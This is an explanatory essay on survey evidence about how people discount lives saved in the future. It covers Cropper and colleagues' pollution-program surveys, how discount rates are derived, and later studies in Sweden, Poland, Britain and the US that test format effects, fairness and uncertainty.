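# How the public discounts future lives: the survey evidence

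## How a choice between present and future lives becomes a discount rate

Discounting future lives means giving a life saved later less weight than a life saved now. Since about 1990, economists and psychologists have tried to measure how much the public does this. They describe two imaginary programs, one that saves some people now and one that saves more people later, and ask people which is better. They then convert the answers into a discount rate, the percentage by which an outcome's weight falls for each year of delay.

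Government agencies can use such a rate because many of their rules cost money now and prevent deaths decades later. The rate also matters for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and for spending to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. As Riedener describes it, the standard argument for longtermism assumes that we should care as much about people in the far future as about people alive today. If the public gave future lives only a small fraction of the weight of present ones, it would seem to reject that assumption.

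### The dispute that prompted the surveys

In *Discounting Human Lives*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991) compared two regulations that cost the same, one saving ten lives now and the other saving ten lives in fifty years. They used the example to show that an agency ranking its programs by cost per life saved has to decide whether to rank the two regulations equally.

In the 1980s the problem became part of a dispute over asbestos. Asbestos causes cancer only after a latency period of roughly 20 to 40 years, so a ban costs money now and saves lives much later. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discounted the dollar costs of its proposed ban but counted the lives equally, whatever their date, according to *Discounting Human Lives* (1992), an article from Resources for the Future, the research institute where Cropper and Portney worked. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB),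 the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wanted the agency to discount both. Clifford Russell's *Discounting Human Life or the Anatomy of a Moral Economic Issue*, also from Resources for the Future, gives an example of the arithmetic that upset people. At 5% a year, preventing 1,000 deaths thirty years from now counts the same as preventing 230 today. At congressional hearings in 1985, Representative James Florio accused OMB of "ghoulishly insisting" on the method, and none of the key EPA witnesses would defend it. The EPA left the lives undiscounted, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned its asbestos rules partly for that reason.

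Official practice is still changing. OMB issued new guidance on regulatory analysis in 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In January 2026 the EPA cut the dollar value it places on preventing one death essentially to zero, according to the American Thoracic Society podcast *How Much Is A Life Worth?*.

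Cropper and Portney (1990) argued in *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs* that both the EPA and OMB had miscalculated the benefits of reducing asbestos risk. The EPA treated the fall in risk as if it began on the day of exposure. OMB discounted the full value of a life over 20 years, but ignored that a person who dies of cancer at 60 loses fewer years than one who dies at 40. In their illustration, with a 5% rate, the shorter remaining life cuts the benefit to 70% of its value at age 40, and discounting for the 20-year delay cuts it further, to 26%. OMB's method would give 38% at the same rate.

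Economists had an argument for discounting that did not depend on anyone's opinion of future people. Robert Dorfman of Harvard told a workshop in September 1985 that if an agency can postpone an investment in lifesaving and earn interest on the money, the result is the same as if it had discounted the lives. The philosopher Douglas McLean told the same workshop that a life saved in 100 years is morally equivalent to one saved tomorrow, but he accepted this argument, the only one of the six he examined that he did. The argument depends on being able to postpone spending, so an agency that must spend a fixed lifesaving budget today still needs to know how much weight to give later lives. Cropper and Portney ended their paper by calling for a survey to find out, and with Sema Aydede they began one in Maryland late in 1990.

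### From an answer to a rate

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked people to suppose that, without new programs, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government can afford only one of two programs, which cost the same. Program A will save 100 lives now, and Program B will save 200 lives 25 years from now. Respondents were asked which they would choose. The researchers deliberately kept the question vague about how the programs work because, in written trials that named real measures such as burning hazardous waste, people reacted more to the incineration than to the numbers.

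This is a choice question: it asks which of two fixed programs the respondent prefers. To get from the answer to a rate, researchers use the weight of a future life, which is the fraction of a present life that a respondent treats as equal to one life saved at the later date. If X lives now are exactly as good as Y lives in T years, the weight is X/Y. Turned upside down, Y/X is the indifference ratio, the number of later lives that match one life now. If the weight shrinks at a steady yearly rate r, it stands at e^(−rT) after T years. Setting that equal to X/Y and solving for r gives

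r = ln(Y/X) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Someone who thinks saving 100 lives now is as good as saving 200 lives in 25 years gives each later life a weight of 0.5 relative to a present one. Their indifference ratio is 2, and their discount rate is ln(2)/25, or about 2.8% a year. Someone who prefers to save the 100 lives now would need more than two later lives to make up for each present one, so their rate is above 2.8%, but we can't tell how far above from this choice alone.

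The formula compounds continuously, whereas a calculation like Russell's compounds once a year, and the gap between the two widens as rates rise. A person who is indifferent between saving 100 lives now and 120 in a year has a rate of 20% by yearly compounding and 18.2% by the formula. The rate also depends heavily on the delay. Someone who considers two later lives equal to one life today has a rate of 13.9% a year if the delay is 5 years, but only 0.7% if it is 100 years. Over a century, a rate of 3% makes about 20 later lives equal to one life today.

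A single choice only sets a bound on the discount rate, so interviewers ask a second question with a different number of later lives. A respondent who picked Program A hears a better version of Program B, say 500 lives. If that person switches to B, the rate lies between 2.8% and 6.4% (ln(5)/25). If the person stays with A, the rate is above 6.4%. A respondent who began with B hears a worse offer, say 120 lives. Switching to A puts the rate between 0.7% and 2.8%, and staying with B puts it below 0.7%. The rate could then be negative, which would mean giving later lives more weight than present ones.

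Even two questions give only a range for each person, so the published rates describe samples. Researchers vary the number of later lives at random and record what share of people choose Program A at each ratio X/Y. That share estimates the proportion of the population with a weight below X/Y, and the ratio at which the sample splits evenly is the median respondent's weight. The median is more practical than a mean because some people might refuse Program B however many lives it saved, and they have no finite rate to average.

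A matching question asks how many people Program B would have to save in 25 years to be as good as saving 100 now, so a single reply gives a discount rate rather than a range. An answer of 300 gives a rate of ln(3)/25, or 4.4% a year.

Cropper and her co-authors preferred choice questions because respondents find them easier. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of research on choices over time, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) found faults in both choice and matching questions. In a series of choices, the first pair tends to bias later answers towards it, and if the later option is always the larger one, people may infer that they are supposed to discount. Matching questions don't give this hint, but people often answer them with round multiples or a crude rule. For example, when asked what sum in n years equals $100 today, many say $100 times n. Frederick (2003)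 ran an experiment to test whether the format matters as much when lives are at stake.

### Steady and falling rates

The formula assumes exponential discounting, which applies the same rate every year. Under hyperbolic discounting, the yearly rate falls as the delay grows. One common version sets the weight after t years at 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls at first. With k at 0.04, a life saved in 25 years has a weight of 0.5, the same as under exponential discounting at 2.8%. For longer delays, the hyperbolic weight is higher.

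| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now, exponential | Later lives equal to one life now, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2 | 2 |
| 50 years | 4 | 3 |
| 100 years | 16 | 5 |
| 1,000 years | about 1.1 trillion | 41 |

Two people can give the same answer about a 25-year delay and still differ by almost any factor in the weight they give to lives in the year 3000. *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* gives a similar series of weights for a constant rate, with 0.55 after 20 years, 0.05 after 100 and roughly one ten-trillionth after 1,000, and treats it as a straightforward consequence of discounting consistently. For longtermists, the shape of the discount curve matters at least as much as the rate a survey finds over a few decades.

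The formula gives the hyperbolic discounter in the table a rate of 2.8% over 25 years and 1.6% over 100. Rates that fall in this way as the delay grows are evidence against a constant rate, but hyperbolic discounting is only one explanation. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue discuss another, from Daniel Read, that people may discount a period more heavily when it is divided into shorter intervals. One long interval would then yield a lower rate than several short ones added together.

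Falling rates also allow preferences to reverse. The hyperbolic discounter above prefers saving 100 lives now to saving 150 lives in 25 years. Delaying both programs by a century reverses this preference, because 100 lives in 100 years count as 20 present lives while 150 lives in 125 years count as 25. An exponential discounter who prefers the earlier program today will still prefer it if both programs are delayed equally.

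### Why someone might choose the present lives

The calculation does not show why respondents chose as they did. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" for wanting well-being sooner rather than later. The narrower idea, pure time preference, means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later, not because it is less certain or less needed. Several other motives lead to the same choice.

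The most obvious reason to choose Program A, apart from valuing future lives less, is doubt that Program B will work. Governments cancel programs, and forecasts fail. A respondent who gives Program B an even chance of working expects it to save 100 people rather than 200, so they have no reason to prefer it to Program A, even if they value a life in 25 years as much as a life today. If that respondent is indifferent between the two, the formula yields a discount rate of 2.8%, all of it due to doubt. Researchers can tell people to treat the later benefit as certain, but Frederick and colleagues think it unclear whether people do, or even can.

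Respondents who have faith in technology, by contrast, expect the later people to be saved whichever program the government picks, so choosing Program A seems to sacrifice no one. Cropper and colleagues (1991) judged it meaningless to compute a trade-off for people who were unwilling to make one, and they calculated their rates both with and without the respondents who gave this reason.

Although respondents are asked to choose for society, they may also consider themselves and their families. A 70-year-old might benefit from Program A but will probably not be alive for Program B, so if self-interest shapes the answers, discount rates should rise with age. Parents of young children may also prefer Program A, because in 25 years their children will be adults and able to look after themselves. Survey respondents gave other reasons too, including that saving lives now means more lives in the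 future, which does not suggest indifference to later generations.

An analyst can't treat these motives as interchangeable. If a forecast of lives saved already allows for the chance that a program fails, a discount rate that includes the public's doubts counts the same risk twice. Faith in technology is a belief about facts, and the respondent may be right or wrong. Of these motives, only pure time preference is a judgment that a life is worth less because it is saved later.

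### One's own later years and other people's lives

Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, builds a framework on two distinctions that help to sort the motives further. The first is between discounting a future outcome because it confers less utility, or well-being, and discounting future utility itself. A rule that prevents a death at 60 may do less good than one that prevents a death at 40 because fewer years remain, and a person can believe this without having any pure time preference. The second is between discounting one's own future utility and discounting that of other people who will be alive in the future.

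The delay between asbestos exposure and illness mostly falls within one person's life, as when a worker breathes the dust at 40 and falls ill at 60. Buried nuclear waste can harm people born generations later. Cropper and Portney distinguished these cases in 1990 as discounting within a generation and across generations, and Revesz's *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives* also treats them as analytically distinct.

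Arguments for discounting one's own future may not justify discounting other people's lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's ties to a future self weaken as plans, loves and ideals change, and that it cannot be irrational to care less about a self to whom one is less connected. On this view, according to the dissertation *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000), discounting one's own future utility is akin to discounting someone else's. But this gives no reason to value a stranger in 2126 less than a stranger today, because both are already other people. Evidence about choices people make for themselves does not automatically apply to choices they make for others either. Researchers have established that people favour the present when their own gains are at stake, but *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* notes that much less is known about decisions that affect the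 well-being of others.

The two-program question does not separate saving people alive today from saving people not yet born. The 200 people Program B saves in 25 years could include the respondent, the respondent's children and people not yet born. With a delay of 100 years, almost all would be people no respondent will ever meet.

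## The case that people value future lives much less

Most of the case rests on three telephone surveys that Cropper and colleagues carried out in 1990 and 1991. In all three, respondents chose between two pollution programs, but the delays differed. In late 1990, interviewers called about 1,000 households in Maryland and gave half of them a delay of 25 years and the other half 100 years. In spring 1991, they called 564 households around Washington, DC, and used a delay of 50 years. That autumn, they called a national sample of 1,000 households and used delays of 5 and 10 years.

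The second question changed the number of later lives in the Maryland and national surveys, but in the Washington survey it changed the delay. Washington respondents who had picked the later program heard the same numbers again with a delay of 100 years, and those who had picked the present one heard them with a delay of 25 years.

The researchers admitted that a phone interview of 12 to 15 minutes is an imperfect way to ask about something this hard. Still, respondents seem to have paid attention to the numbers. The share choosing to save lives now fell steadily as the later program saved more people, and it was higher when the later program saved the same number of people further in the future. Nothing forced the answers into this pattern, since different respondents heard different offers.

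| Delay | Survey | Median discount rate | Later lives equal to one life now | Weight of a later life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | National | 16.8% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 10 years | National | 11.2% | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| 25 years | Maryland | 7.4% | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| 50 years | Washington | 4.8% | 11 | 0.09 |
| 100 years | Maryland | 3.8% | 45 | 0.022 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the rates. The 100-year rate sometimes appears as 3.4% because the article's opening pages give that figure for the median respondent. In the article's results, however, 3.4% is the mean of a fitted distribution, and the median is 3.8%, which matches the ratio of about 45.

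### A rate that falls with delay

The median discount rate falls by more than three-quarters between 5 years and 100 years. If people discounted at a constant rate, it would be roughly the same in every row of the table. Statistical tests also rejected a constant rate. Cairns and van der Pol (1997), in *Constant and decreasing timing aversion for saving lives*, came to the same conclusion using separate data from the general public.

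Cropper and her co-authors fitted a hyperbolic curve to the Maryland and national answers, in which the average person's discount rate in year t is 0.80/t. That is 80% in the first year, 3.2% in year 25 and 0.8% in year 100. (The article prints 0.08 for year 100, but the formula gives 0.008.) These rates are for single years, whereas those in the table are averages over the whole delay. Adding up the yearly rates from year 1 to year T gives 0.80 × ln(T), so one life now counts as much as T^0.80 lives T years from now. Doubling the delay multiplies that number of lives by about 1.7.

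The curve fits the answers loosely. At 25 years it gives 13 later lives for each present one, about twice the median answer, and at 100 years it gives 40, somewhat below the median. The researchers found that a rate falling in a straight line fit better up to 25 years and the hyperbola fit better beyond that. The choice of curve is also somewhat awkward, because Cropper and colleagues (1991) had tested the same form on the Maryland and Washington answers alone and rejected it.

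At 1,000 years, this hyperbola makes about 250 later lives equal to one life now, while a constant 3.8% discount rate makes it about 30 quadrillion. Both numbers are extrapolations, because no one in these surveys answered a question about a delay longer than a century. But the discount rates fall as the delay grows, which is evidence against the second number.

### The median respondent and the mean weight

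The median of 45 later lives per present life is less reliable than it looks. Nearly half of respondents (47%) preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in 100 years, which means they wanted more than 70 later lives for each present one. If another 3%, about 13 of the 442 respondents, had made the same choice, the median would have been above 70. It is impossible to say how far above, because 7,000 was the largest number offered.

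The Washington answers also level off. About 44% chose the present program whether the alternative was to save 1,000 or 15,000 people in 50 years. If that share had been 51%, the median ratio at 50 years would have been over 150. Many of these people were evidently not comparing the numbers. Only the national survey asked directly whether any number of later lives would be enough. About 9% of people asked about a 5-year delay and 12% of those asked about a 10-year delay said that none would.

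By contrast, about 10% of respondents at each delay chose the later program even when it saved fewer people. Some cited a responsibility to future generations. The researchers could not rule out that others thought the government was already doing too little for those generations and wanted to make up for it.

This group hardly affects the median but greatly raises the mean. The published figures allow a rough calculation of the effect, though Cropper and her co-authors did not make it. If 10% of people give a life in 100 years a weight of at least 1, and nobody gives it a weight below zero, the mean weight is at least 0.1, compared with a median of 0.022. One present life is then worth at most 10 lives in 100 years by the mean, rather than the 45 implied by the median.

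The mean weight could be much higher than 0.1. For the 100-year delay, the researchers fitted a bell curve of discount rates with a mean of 3.4% and a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Converting each rate on that curve into a weight and averaging the weights gives 0.98, or almost no discounting. I wouldn't rely on this number, because three-quarters of it comes from the fewer than 3% of people whose weights on the curve are above 5, and no interviewer measured weights that high. Capping every weight at 1 lowers the mean to about 0.19, which is still more than eight times the median.

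The median predicts which program would win a vote, but an analyst adding up everyone's valuations, as in cost-benefit analysis, needs the mean. The median respondent values a life in 100 years at one forty-fifth of a life today, though this ratio does not describe the public as a whole.

### Results from other countries

Surveys elsewhere also find that people discount later lives, but the estimated rates vary. Johannesson and Johansson (1996), in *The discounting of lives saved in future generations*, asked 850 Swedes to choose between saving lives in their own generation and saving lives in future ones. The estimated rates were 25% a year for a delay of 20 years, 12% for 50 years and 8% for 100. At 8% a year, compounded yearly, about 2,200 lives saved 100 years from now are equal to one saved today, which is roughly 50 times the Maryland ratio. Part of the gap might be due to wording,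 since the Swedish question referred to generations while the American one gave only dates.

*Time preferences for the very long term* (Chapman, 2001) found lower discount rates for delays of 30 to 900 years than for delays of 1 to 30 years, consistent with the American surveys. When the delay was the same, people discounted outcomes for future generations about as much as outcomes for the present one. It also made little difference whether a lifesaving program would help people close to the respondent or distant from them. These results support the case in that people gave less weight to lives saved far in the future. They also weaken it, because people seemed to be responding to the delay, and there was no sign of a further discount for belonging to a later generation.

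The highest discount rates come from poorer countries. In *Time preferences for life-saving programs*, Poulos and Whittington (2000) surveyed people in six countries in Africa, Eastern Europe and Asia and found rates much higher than those from the United States and Western Europe, with significant differences between countries. But the delays were short. According to *Explaining environmental health behaviors*, an article on discount rates in rural India, respondents chose between saving lives now and saving lives 2 to 10 years later. Most of the people who would be saved after such delays are already alive. High rates are also common in richer countries for delays of this length. In *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020) cite an early study by Horowitz and Carson that put the average between 4.5% and 12.8% for lives saved 3 to 5 years later.

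A more recent survey found a milder discount. Foltyn-Zarychta (2021), in *Future-Generation Perception*, asked 471 people in Poland how many lives a later flood-control program would have to save to be as good as one that saves 10 people now. The median annual discount rates were 7.7% for a delay of 10 years, 5.5% for 30, 2.6% for 90 and 2.0% for 150. The 90-year rate values about 10 later lives the same as one present life. The most common answer at every delay was a rate of zero, which about a third of respondents gave at 10 years and about a fifth at the longer delays. The sample was somewhat better educated than the country as a whole. The analysis also left out extreme answers, so it may understate how many people would refuse to trade at all.

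Together, these surveys make it hard to dismiss the American result as a quirk of one questionnaire or one country. But their estimates of the size of the discount vary widely. Over roughly a century, the ratio ranges from about 10 in Poland to over 2,000 in Sweden.

### Lives and money

The national survey also asked people to imagine winning a lottery and to choose between $10,000 now and $30,000 in 5 or 10 years. A follow-up question raised or lowered the later sum. The median discount rate for money over five years was 20%, close to the 16.8% for lives. People who always chose the $10,000 now also discounted lives at higher rates. Cropper and her co-authors found this reassuring because the public seemed to agree with OMB.

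The resemblance is partly in the averages, since rates for lives varied about twice as much between people as rates for money did. Question order also mattered. In the fitted model, rates for lives started at 37% a year for the half of the sample who answered the lottery question first, compared with 30% for those who answered about lives first. The researchers called the effect slight, but it suggests that thinking about a lottery prize made some people treat lives a little more like one.

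Later results are mixed. Chapman found similar discount rates for saving lives, improving health and financial benefits. In Poland, the median rate for money over 10 years was 25.6%, more than three times the rate for lives, and the rate for money was higher at every delay.

### What respondents said about their choices

People who chose the present program both times were asked why. In the Washington survey, they answered in their own words. 32% said that one should live day by day, 31% said that technological progress would save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. In Maryland, interviewers read out a list of reasons, and 47% picked the statement that lives in the future "will be saved some other way."

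This is the most damaging objection to the headline figures, because anyone who expects the later lives to be saved anyway can value them fully and still choose Program A.

Cropper and her co-authors replied that most of the discount remained in their 1991 analysis when they excluded respondents who expected later lives to be saved anyway. The mean rate fell from about 8% to 6.5% at 25 years and from about 3% to 2.7% at 100 years. At these rates, the number of later lives valued the same as one present life fell from about 7 to 5 at 25 years and from about 20 to 15 at 100 years.

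The reply answers the technology objection in its simplest form, but it has gaps. Only people who chose Program A twice gave their reasons, so a respondent who had some faith in technology but switched away from Program A when the second offer was large enough stayed in the sample. The Maryland respondents were also limited to one reason.

The researchers also did not remove people who said the future was uncertain, because they considered that a legitimate reason to save lives now. For doubt to explain the whole discount, the median respondent would have to think that a program promising benefits in 25 years was about 16% as likely to deliver as one that works now, and that a program promising them in 100 years was about 2% as likely. The first figure is pessimistic but believable for a government promise. The second is less believable as a considered forecast, though some people may well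 be that sceptical about a plan that has to last a century. The researchers did not ask people in the 1990 and 1991 surveys how likely they thought the programs were to succeed, so those surveys cannot show whether doubt explains the discount. Later experiments that state the odds of success test this more directly.

### Testing self-interest

Respondents might also choose the present program because they or their families could benefit from it. In the national survey, 40% said they had considered this, but they were not significantly more likely than other respondents to choose Program A.

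The results by age gave the self-interest explanation more support. For delays of 25 years or more, each additional ten years of age raised the discount rate by about 0.7 percentage points. Having children under 18 at home raised the rate by about 1.5 points at those delays, but had no significant effect at 5 or 10 years, when most of those children would still be young. Both results fit the explanation, but the effects are modest. A 70-year-old's rate would be only about 2 points higher than a 40-year-old's, which leaves most of the discount at 25 years unexplained.

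Black respondents had higher discount rates than others, by about 3 points at the long delays and 6.5 at the short ones, after adjusting for income and education. The researchers suggested shorter life expectancy or cultural factors as possible reasons but tested neither. Income and education had no independent effect.

The age effect has not replicated well elsewhere. In Poland, younger people and people without children were more likely to discount later lives, the reverse of the American pattern. In Britain, the charity-research group SoGive and the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 502 people whether it was morally better to save one person today or various numbers of people 500 years from now. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports that 18% consistently preferred saving the one person today, even over 1,000 people later. That share rose with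 age to 35% among those aged 55 to 64, then fell among the oldest. None of the respondents will be alive in 500 years, so self-interest can hardly explain the differences between age groups.

If people favour early benefits because they hope to be alive for them, support for a policy should drop abruptly once its benefits would arrive after their death, and further delay should then matter little. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, ran a sharper test by looking for this drop in an experiment. The hypothesis and analysis were preregistered in April 2023, before the data were collected. The 2,405 participants, all in the United Kingdom and in three age groups of about 800, each made eight choices between pairs of lifesaving policies. The policies varied at random in cost, policy area, number of lives saved and delay. About half the participants saw the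 delay as a number of years, from 10 to 100. The others read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after its end or long after.

People preferred earlier benefits, but support did not drop especially sharply when benefits moved past their own death. In the version that described timing in words, moving the benefits from within the participant's lifetime to shortly after it lowered the chance of choosing a policy by 8 percentage points. Moving them from within the lifetime to long after death lowered it by 14 points. Participants aged 20 to 34 would mostly expect to die between 50 and 65 years from now. Among them, delaying the benefits from 50 to 65 years lowered the chance by 4 points, and delaying them from 65 to 100 years lowered it by 12. The second delay is more than twice as long, and the drop per year was similar for both, at about 0.3 points.

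Barnfield recontacted 1,995 participants to ask whether they had children and how long they expected to live. According to the study's *Supplementary Material*, parents and non-parents had nearly the same preferences, and using people's own life expectancy instead of an assumed one did not change the pattern. These checks were not preregistered.

The experiment supports the existence of a discount more strongly than it supports a steep one. The number of lives saved mattered more than the timing, and people much preferred policies that saved 100,000 lives far in the future to policies that saved 500 within their lifetime. That is 200 later lives for each earlier one, so the preference is compatible with a median ratio of 45. It is harder to reconcile with the Maryland survey, in which 47% turned down 70 later lives in favor of one earlier life. Barnfield thinks uncertainty is the more likely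 reason people prefer earlier benefits, because a policy that takes longer to work has more chances to fail, whether or not the respondent lives to see the result.

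## The case that the answer depends on the question

Most of the surveys described so far used choice questions. Frederick's 2003 experiment tested whether asking about the trade-off in other ways changed the answers. Frederick and colleagues had already found "spectacular variation" in discount rates across three decades of studies. The life-saving studies in Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, had also raised doubts about whether people care much less about future generations.

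### Frederick's seven formats

Frederick surveyed 401 registered voters and students using seven question formats: choice, matching, rating, total, sequence, equity and context. Matching questions gave lower discount rates than choice questions, and in many formats respondents showed no preference for the present generation.

Part of his explanation was that people take choice questions as a hint that they are supposed to discount. Formats also differ in what they bring to mind. For example, some wordings may make people wonder whether a distant program will work.

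Experiments with money suggest that people take cues from the numbers in a question as well as from its format. Choice questions gave higher discount rates than matching questions when the later sums went up to $85,000, but lower rates when they went up to only $10,000. Something similar could have happened in the Maryland survey, which offered some people as many as 7,000 later lives in place of 100 present ones. If a huge offer makes a huge ratio seem normal, fewer people will accept the offer, and the estimated discount will go up.

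In the same experiments with money, however, rates from choice questions predicted real behaviour such as smoking better than rates from matching did, so matching isn't clearly the better measure. It is hard to see how anyone could run that check on lives saved in a century, so there is no outside standard for deciding which format is right.

One of Frederick's questions offered two programs that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in "your generation". The second would save 100 each in that generation, "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation". *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) reports that 80% of people chose the second program.

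This is hard to reconcile with steep discounting. If the two later generations are 25 and 50 years away and have the median weights from the American surveys, 0.16 and 0.09, the second program is worth only 125 present lives. Four-fifths of people would then have given up the equivalent of 175 present lives.

Equal weights don't explain the result either, because someone who counts every life the same and cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one program to the other. Fairness probably explains such a lopsided vote, since the first program leaves two generations with nothing. When people rate whole sequences of lives saved over time, they also tend to prefer that the lives saved be spread out. A person could discount later lives heavily and still object to a program that gives later generations nothing, so the 80% figure can't be turned into a discount rate.

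### The same trade-off from the other end

The order of the two programs should not matter. Someone who treats five later lives as equal to one present life would need 500 later lives to make up for 100 present ones. If the question were reversed, the same person would need 20 present lives to make up for 100 later ones.

*Saving Lives in the Present versus Saving Lives in the Future* (Johannesson and Johansson, 1997) reports a telephone survey of about 1,700 people. One sample compared 100 lives today with various numbers of future lives, and another compared 100 future lives with various numbers of lives today. Switching which number was fixed had a major impact on the results. If two comparable groups imply very different ratios because of this switch, no single discount rate describes both.

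This finding is a problem for the case for steep discounting, because that case relies on American and Swedish surveys whose questions started from the present. But it doesn't show that there is no discount, since two questions can give very different rates that are both above zero.

### Dividing lives among three generations

Graham and colleagues put Frederick's question about generations to a much stronger sample. They bought space in a national face-to-face survey of a random sample of British adults, with a response rate of 50% to 55%. Nearly 10,000 people answered one of four versions of the question between 2013 and 2015.

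In the first version, the government could afford only one of three health policies. All three cost the same, would start next year and would last 30 years. Each would save six million lives, but the policies differed in how many of those lives would be from the respondent's generation, their children's and their grandchildren's.

When more than half the sample chose the equal split, the researchers worried that people were picking it because it looked fair, without thinking about how much each generation mattered to them. They replaced the equal split with a policy that saved more lives in each successive generation. They ran both versions again with disastrous floods in place of deaths.

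| Version | Split between own, children's and grandchildren's generation | Share choosing it, lives | Share choosing it, floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| With equal shares | 3 : 2 : 1 | 13% | 29% |
| | 2 : 2 : 2 | 54% | 40% |
| | 0 : 3 : 3 | 26% | 26% |
| Without equal shares | 3 : 2 : 1 | 23% | 32% |
| | 1 : 2 : 3 | 51% | 40% |
| | 0 : 3 : 3 | 22% | 21% |

The remaining respondents had no preference. Since the totals are equal, anyone who simply adds up lives and gives later generations even slightly less weight should choose the 3 : 2 : 1 policy, but only 13% did. That share rose to 23% when the equal split was not an option, so the researchers were right to worry about fairness. Even then, 73% chose a policy that favoured later generations.

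Fairness can't easily explain why more than a fifth of people chose a policy that saved nobody in their own generation. At the American median weights, that policy is worth less than a quarter as much as the 3:2:1 policy.

Support for the policy that drew about half the votes on lives is harder to interpret. In both versions, this policy was the middle option, saving more people in the respondent's own generation than one alternative and fewer than the other. People often avoid extremes when they are unsure, which would explain why its share fell only from 54% to 51% when the researchers halved the number of lives it saved in that generation.

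A more common objection is that the wording invites family feeling. Earlier surveys asked about anonymous lives, whereas "your children's generation" makes people think of their own children. Graham and colleagues designed the flood questions to reduce this effect, hoping that damage to buildings and infrastructure would stir less emotion than deaths. The share favouring their own generation rose to 29% and 32%, but remained a minority. The test is incomplete because the flood questions still named children and grandchildren. They were also asked during and after a winter of severe flooding in Britain, which may have affected the answers in either direction.

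On the questions about lives, most people who had never had responsibility for a child did not choose the policy that most favoured their own generation (87% in the first version and 73% in the second). After adjustment for age, education and health, they were somewhat more likely to choose it than people who had raised children, so family feeling probably plays a part. But it can't be the main reason for these answers unless people without children were thinking of nieces, nephews or children they hoped to have.

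Graham and colleagues also reply that the distinction does not hold in practice, since a policy that protects one person's grandchildren protects everyone else's too. That is reasonable for policies on this timescale, but less convincing for people who will live centuries from now, whom hardly anyone thinks of as family.

A bigger problem is that "your children's generation" doesn't specify when lives would be saved. The policies would start next year, and many members of that generation are already alive. For a 70-year-old respondent, they are people in their forties. Saving one of them may involve little or no delay, and it may mean saving someone younger. Cropper and colleagues found that people attach less importance to saving older people than younger ones. Some of the apparent concern for the future in Britain could therefore be a preference for saving people with more years left to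 live.

Mentioning generations does not always produce generous answers. Johannesson and Johansson's 1996 survey in Sweden also referred to generations, but found steeper discounts than the American surveys. In a later Swedish experiment, *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) reminded 1,615 adults of their families by asking about their current and planned children and telling them how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years. The participants still favoured the present when they divided a fixed amount of imaginary resources between people living today and people living in 2100, 2300 and 2500.

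On average, participants gave the present generation a disproportionate share, and each later generation received less than the one before. The best-fitting curve dropped once after the present generation and then declined further with distance, but it fitted only slightly better than a constant discount rate. Participants favoured the present even though splitting the resources evenly was an obvious option, as it was in the British survey.

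The two results are compatible. The Swedish experiment covered almost 500 years, while the British one stopped at grandchildren. The Swedish participants also divided resources rather than lives. A person might give less to people in 2500 because they will probably be richer, yet think their deaths just as bad as deaths today. Agneman and colleagues acknowledge that such an abstract task gives noisy measurements.

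### What happens when people know the odds

None of these questions shows whether people choose the present because they doubt that distant programs will work, but there is some reason to think this doubt matters a great deal. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How much do we value future generations*, conclude that their results on environmental policy point to widespread "effectiveness scepticism", meaning doubt that a policy will achieve its aim.

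In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law et al. (2024) included the odds of saving a life in the question. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform. In one study, 489 people chose between a 50% chance of saving one person now and some chance of saving one person in 100 years. The second chance rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and the researchers recorded where each person switched to the future life. They counted a switch between 50% and 60% as 55%.

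The average switching point was 58.4%. If people multiply the value of a life by the chance of saving it, a 50% chance of saving a present life is worth the same as a 58.4% chance of saving a future one, so the future life has a weight of 50/58.4, or about 0.86. That is a discount rate of 0.16% a year, compared with 3.8% in Maryland for the same delay. Law et al. reported the switching points but did not make this conversion.

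A second study, with 499 people, was identical except that the future program would save ten people. Anyone who gave each future life a weight of 0.86 should have accepted that program at a chance of about 6%, but the average switching point was 51.8%. The same calculation gives each future life a weight of about 0.10, or a discount rate of 2.3% a year.

| Delay | Chance required to save one future life | Weight of that life | Chance required to save ten future lives | Weight of each life |
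|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 58.4% | 0.86 | 51.8% | 0.097 |
| 1,000 years | 60.1% | 0.83 | 56.6% | 0.088 |
| 10,000 years | 62.1% | 0.81 | 60.5% | 0.083 |
| 100,000 years | 65.5% | 0.76 | 62.7% | 0.080 |

Making the delay a thousand times longer barely changes the calculated weight of each future life, but asking about ten lives instead of one cuts it by almost nine-tenths. People valued a program to save ten future lives only about 13% more than a program to save one. If people hardly respond to the number of lives, the calculated weight of each life will fall as the number rises, whatever they think about the future.

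The answers fit fairly well with a simpler rule, in which people pick whichever program is more likely to work and pay little attention to the date or the number of lives. People following this rule would switch at 55% if they broke a tie at 50% in favour of the present, and at 45% if they broke it in favour of the future. Both 100-year averages are close to that range. The calculation assumes that people multiplied lives by probabilities, which many of them probably didn't do.

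The averages also leave out most respondents. Law et al. counted only those who switched exactly once, roughly 154 of the 489 in the first study and 203 of the 499 in the second. Anyone who preferred a 50% chance of saving a person now to the certainty of saving one in 100 years never switched, so the average that produced the weight of 0.86 excluded the people who discounted most steeply.

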